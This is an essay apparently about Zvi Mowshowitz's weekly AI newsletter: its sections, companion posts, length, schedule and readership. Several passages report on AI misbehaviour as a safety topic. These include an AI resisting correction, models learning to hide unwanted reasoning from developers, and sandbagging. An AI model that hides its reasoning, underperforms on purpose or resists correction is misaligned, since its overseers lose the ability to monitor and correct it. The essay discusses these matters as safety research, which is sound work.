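The two sections on AI killing everyone usually come after the alignment section. In "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone" in AI #100, Zvi responded to Roon, who saw no point in slowing down without a good answer to "slow down and do what?" Zvi had seen three plausible answers. The first was to make people more intelligent, and Yudkowsky guessed that they would need 15 to 30 more IQ points than the mathematician John von Neumann had. The second was to wait until researchers knew how to build the AI safely, though Zvi agreed that Roon could fairly ask how they would find out. The third was that nobody needs a plan for the extra time, because people who don't know how to build the AI safely shouldn't build it.

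The next section, "Other People Not As Worried About AI Killing Everyone", consisted largely of replies to a question about when developers should work out how to make a superintelligence safe. The choices were apparently before building it, while building it, or some still more relaxed option, which one person summed up as "pedal to the metal". One reply supported "before" with the example of the physicist Enrico Fermi, who designed safeguards for the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in Chicago Pile-1, without ever having seen one, because he had a good theory.

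Zvi then argued against "while building it". His argument is short and leaves part of the third step unstated, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers who give this answer don't yet know how to make the AI safe. If they did, they could answer "before".
2. Being in the middle of the work must therefore give them that ability, and must do so reliably.
3. Nothing else that they gain during the work would be enough, so they must be relying on the AI itself to solve the problem.
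4. At that point the AI is not aligned, and they have no plan for aligning it.
5. They are therefore telling an unaligned system that is smarter than they are to align itself, without knowing how it will do so.

A LessWrong commenter strongly disagreed with the third step, writing that "while doing it" need not mean using the AI. The commenter said it can mean that a team discovers difficult cases during development and gains knowledge and skills it lacked at the start, as happens in most engineering projects. The team may have a general plan and still expect to work out the details later.

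The objection is right that the third step does not follow, since engineers often learn from partly finished systems and AI researchers can learn from weaker models. But the commenter did not show that this knowledge will be enough. Most engineering teams can survive a failed prototype and fix the fault. If a system is smart enough to resist correction, its makers may not get a second attempt, and lessons from weaker models may not apply to it.

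Zvi's next paragraph is closer to the commenter's view than his argument suggests. He hoped that Roon and others meant "before", with a deadline that had not yet arrived. On this view, companies can learn how to align AI while they build it, releasing a series of models and using them to help, as long as they solve the problem before the models become too powerful. The commenter's general plan would fit this well. The main remaining disagreement is whether a team must stop building at some point if it has not found the details.

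### Forecasts, jokes and unequal lengths

"Quiet Speculations" comes before these arguments and covers forecasts and rumours. In AI #100 it included a post by Sam Altman, who told people to cut their expectations "100x" because OpenAI had not built AGI. It also included forecasts that gave OpenAI a 50% chance of scoring 50% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2025, and a 4% chance of reaching 90%. Zvi thought these numbers were too low but not crazy.

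A longer item was about who would profit if everyone had a cheap AI that could answer any question, like a genie. The game developer Lars Doucet argued that people with the skill to ask for the right things would gain more than owners of capital. Zvi doubted that this would help many people, because a skilled person who started a business would face endless competition from others with the same genie, and a real genie could also build a better genie.

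"The Lighter Side" in AI #100 included a joke that internet access on United Airlines would raise American GDP by one percentage point. Another joke was a story about schoolboys who obey Claude in everything, which Zvi noted with regret did not seem to be true.

These sections vary in length from week to week. In the audio version of AI #97, "Rhetorical Innovation" ran for about one minute, the alignment section for about six and "Quiet Speculations" for about eleven. In AI #100, three weeks later, each of the three had between 800 and 1,000 words. A short section in one issue is therefore weak evidence of how much Zvi cares about its subject.

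### Do opponents get a fair hearing?

Zvi often quotes opponents at length and sometimes improves their case, as he did for Roon. He can also judge a proposal separately from its presentation. In AI #100, he condemned the head of Scale AI for using the language of war about AI and China, but called four of the company's five recommendations good. He gave the fifth, regulating particular uses of AI, a "0% chance of working", arguing that rules for medicine or hiring do little to control a system that is more capable than people and available to everyone.

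He also defends people he usually criticizes. When two Democratic senators asked Altman to explain a $1 million donation to Trump's inauguration, Zvi took Altman's side, because it was a personal donation and most of the questions were about company decisions. He asked what the senators would say if Republicans sent similar letters to companies that helped Democrats.

However, his language can be dismissive. He accused David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, of "Obvious Nonsense" for measuring victory over China by Nvidia's share of chip sales. He used the same phrase about Altman's "gentle singularity", the idea that AI could become superintelligent without changing people's lives much. He does give reasons. On chips, he argued that China had nothing comparable to sell, and he accepted that there was a case for sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia if the safeguards were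 good. But readers who have seen an argument called obvious nonsense are less likely to weigh it carefully.

His choice of opponents is a bigger problem. In the "Whistling in the Dark" section of AI #100, Zvi represented the view that AGI is not close by quoting a developer who said there had been no real progress since 2017 and that the best models could not reliably add. He answered, "What can I say. We get letters." Many sceptics have better arguments. The section for people who are less worried had the same weakness that week, because its replies were mostly one-liners and jokes. Roon's question about what to do with extra time was a much stronger challenge, but Zvi put it in the section for people who are worried.

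## Companion posts, length, schedule and readers

Zvi published about five posts in a normal week of 2025, including the roundup. Most of the others were *companion posts*, each on a single subject, such as the state-law moratorium or *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some had nothing to do with AI, including posts about elementary schools, dating and air travel.

### When a story gets its own post

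Zvi began the week of 28 July 2025 with a post on AI companions. He then wrote about Tea (an app where women warned each other about men) and college admissions. AI #127 followed on Thursday. On Friday he published *The Week in AI Governance*, explaining at the start that there had been enough governance news that week "to spin it out".

Much of Friday's post could have gone under "The Quest for Sane Regulations", and one of its headings, "The Quest Against Regulations", plays on that name. Under that heading, Zvi discussed a plan by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, to run an AI tool over roughly 200,000 federal regulations. According to a presentation obtained by the Washington Post, about half of them could be eliminated. Zvi said he was keener than most people on fewer regulations, and he liked the idea of a tool to find rules that no law required. But he objected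 to the assumption that every such rule was worth cutting.

Mowshowitz thought the week's underreported story was the European Union's Code of Practice for AI. Every important AI company except Meta had agreed to sign at least its safety chapter. In his view, this strengthened their commitments considerably and added a way to enforce them. Elon Musk's xAI signed only that chapter and called the others overreach.

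Giving governance its own post also left Zvi space to reconsider his earlier views. He had recently praised the concrete proposals in the administration's AI Action Plan. He still liked them, but now worried that officials would take such praise as approval of the plan's language about winning a race, which he considered quite likely to "get us all killed".

China had just released its own action plan. The news reports Zvi saw did not link to the text, so he had OpenAI's o3 find and translate it. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, had cited the ninth point as evidence that China wanted the public sector to lead AI innovation. Zvi compared the two translations and argued that both were about governments using AI in public services, which the American plan also favoured. His argument works with Kratsios's wording too, so it does not depend on the chatbot's translation, which would be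 weak support for a claim about Chinese policy.

Other stories got their own posts because they moved too fast for a weekly roundup. Zvi had told readers in AI #100, in January, to pay attention to DeepSeek's r1. Within days DeepSeek's app was at the top of the App Store and share prices had fallen. Zvi covered the panic on Monday, and by Wednesday he had enough new material for another post, *DeepSeek*. He repeated a warning that the widely quoted figure of $5.5 million, which people were treating as the full cost of creating r1, was the direct computing cost of training an earlier model, v3.

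Major new models usually get several posts. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, Zvi first covered the basic facts and the model card, then other people's reactions, and finally wrote a synthesis with his own view. This order makes sense because the developer's documents are available at once, but users need some days to find out what a model is good for. Zvi concluded that GPT-5 was a clear upgrade that fell well short of the hype. He also thought that people in the White House had wrongly taken it as a sign that AI progress was slowing, and he wrote further posts to argue against that view.

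### Arguments that outlast the week

In March Zvi published "The Most Forbidden Technique", which warns against training an AI model on what developers can see of its reasoning. They can see some of it by reading what the model writes out or through interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. If they find unwanted reasoning and train the model until it no longer appears, the model may have stopped reasoning that way, or it may have learned to hide it. The training rewards both equally because it responds only to what the developers can see. If the model has learned to hide the reasoning, they have lost their means of noticing the problem.

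This worry was also behind Zvi's objection, in AI #100, to training away a model's sandbagging. How strong the argument is depends on how often training hides a thought instead of removing it, which is a question for experiments. The argument takes several steps and does not depend on any one week's news, so repeating it under the alignment heading every time it became relevant would have been awkward. With a separate post, he could refer to it by name.

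He did the same in February with "Levels of Friction". People usually ask whether an action is legal or possible. Zvi proposed asking how hard it is, on a scale from 0 to 5:

| Level | What the action is like |
|---|---|
| 0 | The default, or a requirement |
| 1 | Legal, common and easy |
| 2 | Safe but annoying |
| 3 | Tricky or risky |
| 4 | Seriously illegal |
| 5 | Something society is really determined to stop |

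AI makes many actions take less effort. Zvi thinks this is bad by default, because some systems work only while using them takes effort. For example, when a job application takes an hour, people apply mainly for jobs they want, and an employer can read the applications. If an AI can send hundreds of applications, the employer needs another way to choose. Zvi's comment in AI #108 on removing watermarks applies the same idea.

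People who read only the roundup miss the detail that Zvi puts in companion posts. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, he called it the main event of the week and then wrote a roundup about everything else. Readers of that roundup learn that the model exists and is very strong, but have to look elsewhere for the evidence.

### A weekly post that comes every week

The roundup normally appears on Thursday. AI #97 came out on 2 January 2025 and Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026) on 3 December 2026, exactly 100 weeks later, so he averaged one issue a week over that period. He had been slightly less regular in the first two years.

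At least one roundup did not come out on a Thursday. AI #164 appeared on Friday 17 April 2026 because Mowshowitz gave Thursday to a post about the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which people were arguing about a lot. The next roundup was back on Thursday.

The numbering doesn't show how much Zvi wrote, because a roundup split into two parts counts as one number. He split AI #121 in June 2025 because it had reached what he called his "soft limit". He mostly kept the usual order of sections and left some videos, policy disputes and stories about misbehaving AI for the next day. Splitting the issue kept all of its material in the weekly series. That same week he was also considering his other remedy for an overlong issue, a companion post, which would have moved the OpenAI Files out of the series.

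He wrote then that he did not intend to make a habit of splitting issues and that he would "(once again!)" raise the bar for what he included. But he split AI #131 at the end of August, AI #132 the week after, and AI #156 the following February.

### How long the issues are

AI #100 has about 117,000 characters, a typical length for early 2025. AI #102, published two weeks later, has 113,678. Dividing a post's character count by 6.2, the approximate number of characters per word in AI #100, gives an estimate of its word count.

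| Post | Date in 2025 | Characters | Estimated words |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI #100 | 23 January | about 117,000 | 19,000 |
| AI #102 | 6 February | 113,678 | 18,300 |
| *The Week in AI Governance* | 1 August | 43,799 | 7,100 |

The two roundups have a median length of about 115,000 characters, or 18,600 words, which takes slightly more than an hour and a half to read at 200 words a minute. They are close in length, but two issues from the same fortnight are weak evidence of the length of the year's other issues. The summer's split issues were probably longer, counting both parts, because Zvi split them for having too much material.

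The governance post is more than a third as long as AI #100, so moving a subject into its own post can shorten the roundup considerably without reducing what a subscriber receives that week. Four companion posts of that length and a roundup of median length would total around 47,000 words, or nearly four hours of reading. This estimate is based on the length of only one companion post, but even if the others were half as long, the total would be over 30,000 words.

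### Who reads it

Anyone can read the posts for free. Zvi accepts paid subscriptions, but paying subscribers get nothing extra. On the blog's About page, he asks people not to pay unless they can afford it and want to give him money. He says the money motivates him, helps him justify the time and might allow him to hire help. In 2026 he still had no plans for even a subscriber-only comment thread.

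Mowshowitz publishes the posts on both Substack and WordPress. Copies also go to LessWrong, and a separate podcast has narrated versions. Other people may republish his work if they name him as the author and link to the original, but a site that normally pays guest writers must pay him too. The audience is hard to count because a Substack total would leave out people who read only on LessWrong and include subscribers who never open the emails.

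There is no known dated figure for subscribers. Reletter, a commercial newsletter directory, labels *Don't Worry About the Vase* as having "Hundreds of paid subscribers" but shows the total only to its customers. The label is no guide to the number of readers, because people have no practical reason to pay.

The best evidence about the trend is Zvi's own statement at the end of 2025 that growth in views had "stagnated" that year after being strong before. He gave no numbers. He was disappointed and thought he probably needed new ways to reach people, but he also said that growth had never been the main goal and that he was confident of reaching many of the people he most wanted to. He promised a survey of readers "some time in the near future", but no published results are known.

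By November 2026, Mowshowitz sounded more satisfied. In *AI #196* (2026), he thanked his readers for listening and wrote that many people took his advice, in public and in private, and that he had become trusted to distribute "remarkably large amounts of money" to causes he believed in. He serves as a recommender for Lightcone Commons, which helps donors who lack the time to choose for themselves. If he is right, his subscriber count is a poor measure of his influence, but this is his own impression, and writers hear mostly from people who like their work.

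Likes give a small clue about which posts readers prefer. Among Mowshowitz's posts from April 2026, AI #164 had 62 likes, the Patel interview post from the day before had 112, and his first post on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had 149. Three posts on Claude Opus 4.7 from the following week had between 48 and 68. Readers therefore seem to have liked the roundup about as much as an ordinary model review, and less than posts on the biggest stories. However, likes don't measure how many people read a post, and someone who visits the roundup for only two sections may never click the like button.

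### Too much to read

Some LessWrong readers skip or skim the roundups, partly because of their length. At the end of 2025, Zvi wrote that he knew the amount of content "can be overwhelming". He intended to publish fewer words in 2026 and to be more willing to skip days. He also wanted to drop minor matters so that important ones did not get buried, and to spend more time on posts with lasting value.

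Mowshowitz planned to write lasting posts even though they might not get lasting attention, since almost all views came within a few days of publication. As an example of what had gone wrong, he cited his unfinished review of *Open Socrates*, a book that warns against living life 15 minutes at a time. He said other things had kept coming up, which he admitted was about the worst possible excuse.

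Mowshowitz had planned to skip days, but he published at least one post on each of the 11 weekdays from 9 to 23 April 2026, including three on Claude Mythos and three on Claude Opus 4.7. The Opus 4.7 posts began less than a week after the Mythos posts ended. He also wrote about coding agents and political violence.

The roundups may have become slightly shorter. One 2026 issue, from the week when Mowshowitz named GLM-5.2 the best open model, has 16,940 words, around a tenth fewer than AI #100 or AI #102. But a single issue could easily be that much shorter by chance.

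Mowshowitz wrote AI #196 just after returning from what he called a real vacation. He had already covered several of the biggest stories in separate posts, including Claude and Levent Alpoge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis and Huang's return as head of Nvidia, but he wrote that this still left "an unusually large weekly post". It has 31 headings, compared with 25 in AI #100.

A week later, in AI #197, Mowshowitz said that he had gone back to the "full seven-day schedule" and was still behind. He did not say whether this meant writing or publishing every day. That week's introduction links to five companion posts: one on OpenAI's new model Astra 6.2, two on other OpenAI announcements, a monthly roundup of subjects other than AI, and one on charitable giving. Including the weekly AI roundup, he published at least six posts that week, more than the usual five. He postponed a paper from the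 Center for AI Safety to the following week and hoped to write over the weekend about a major development in cryptography.

His explanation was that too many big things were happening. This reasonably excuses the word count, since he could not have known in December 2025 how much news 2026 would bring. It is a less convincing reason to keep minor items, because choosing matters more in a busier week. Choosing is also harder because he offers readers both broad coverage of the week and his own judgement on the stories that matter most. He could cut the coverage and leave product news to others, but some people read him so that they don't have to follow the news anywhere else.
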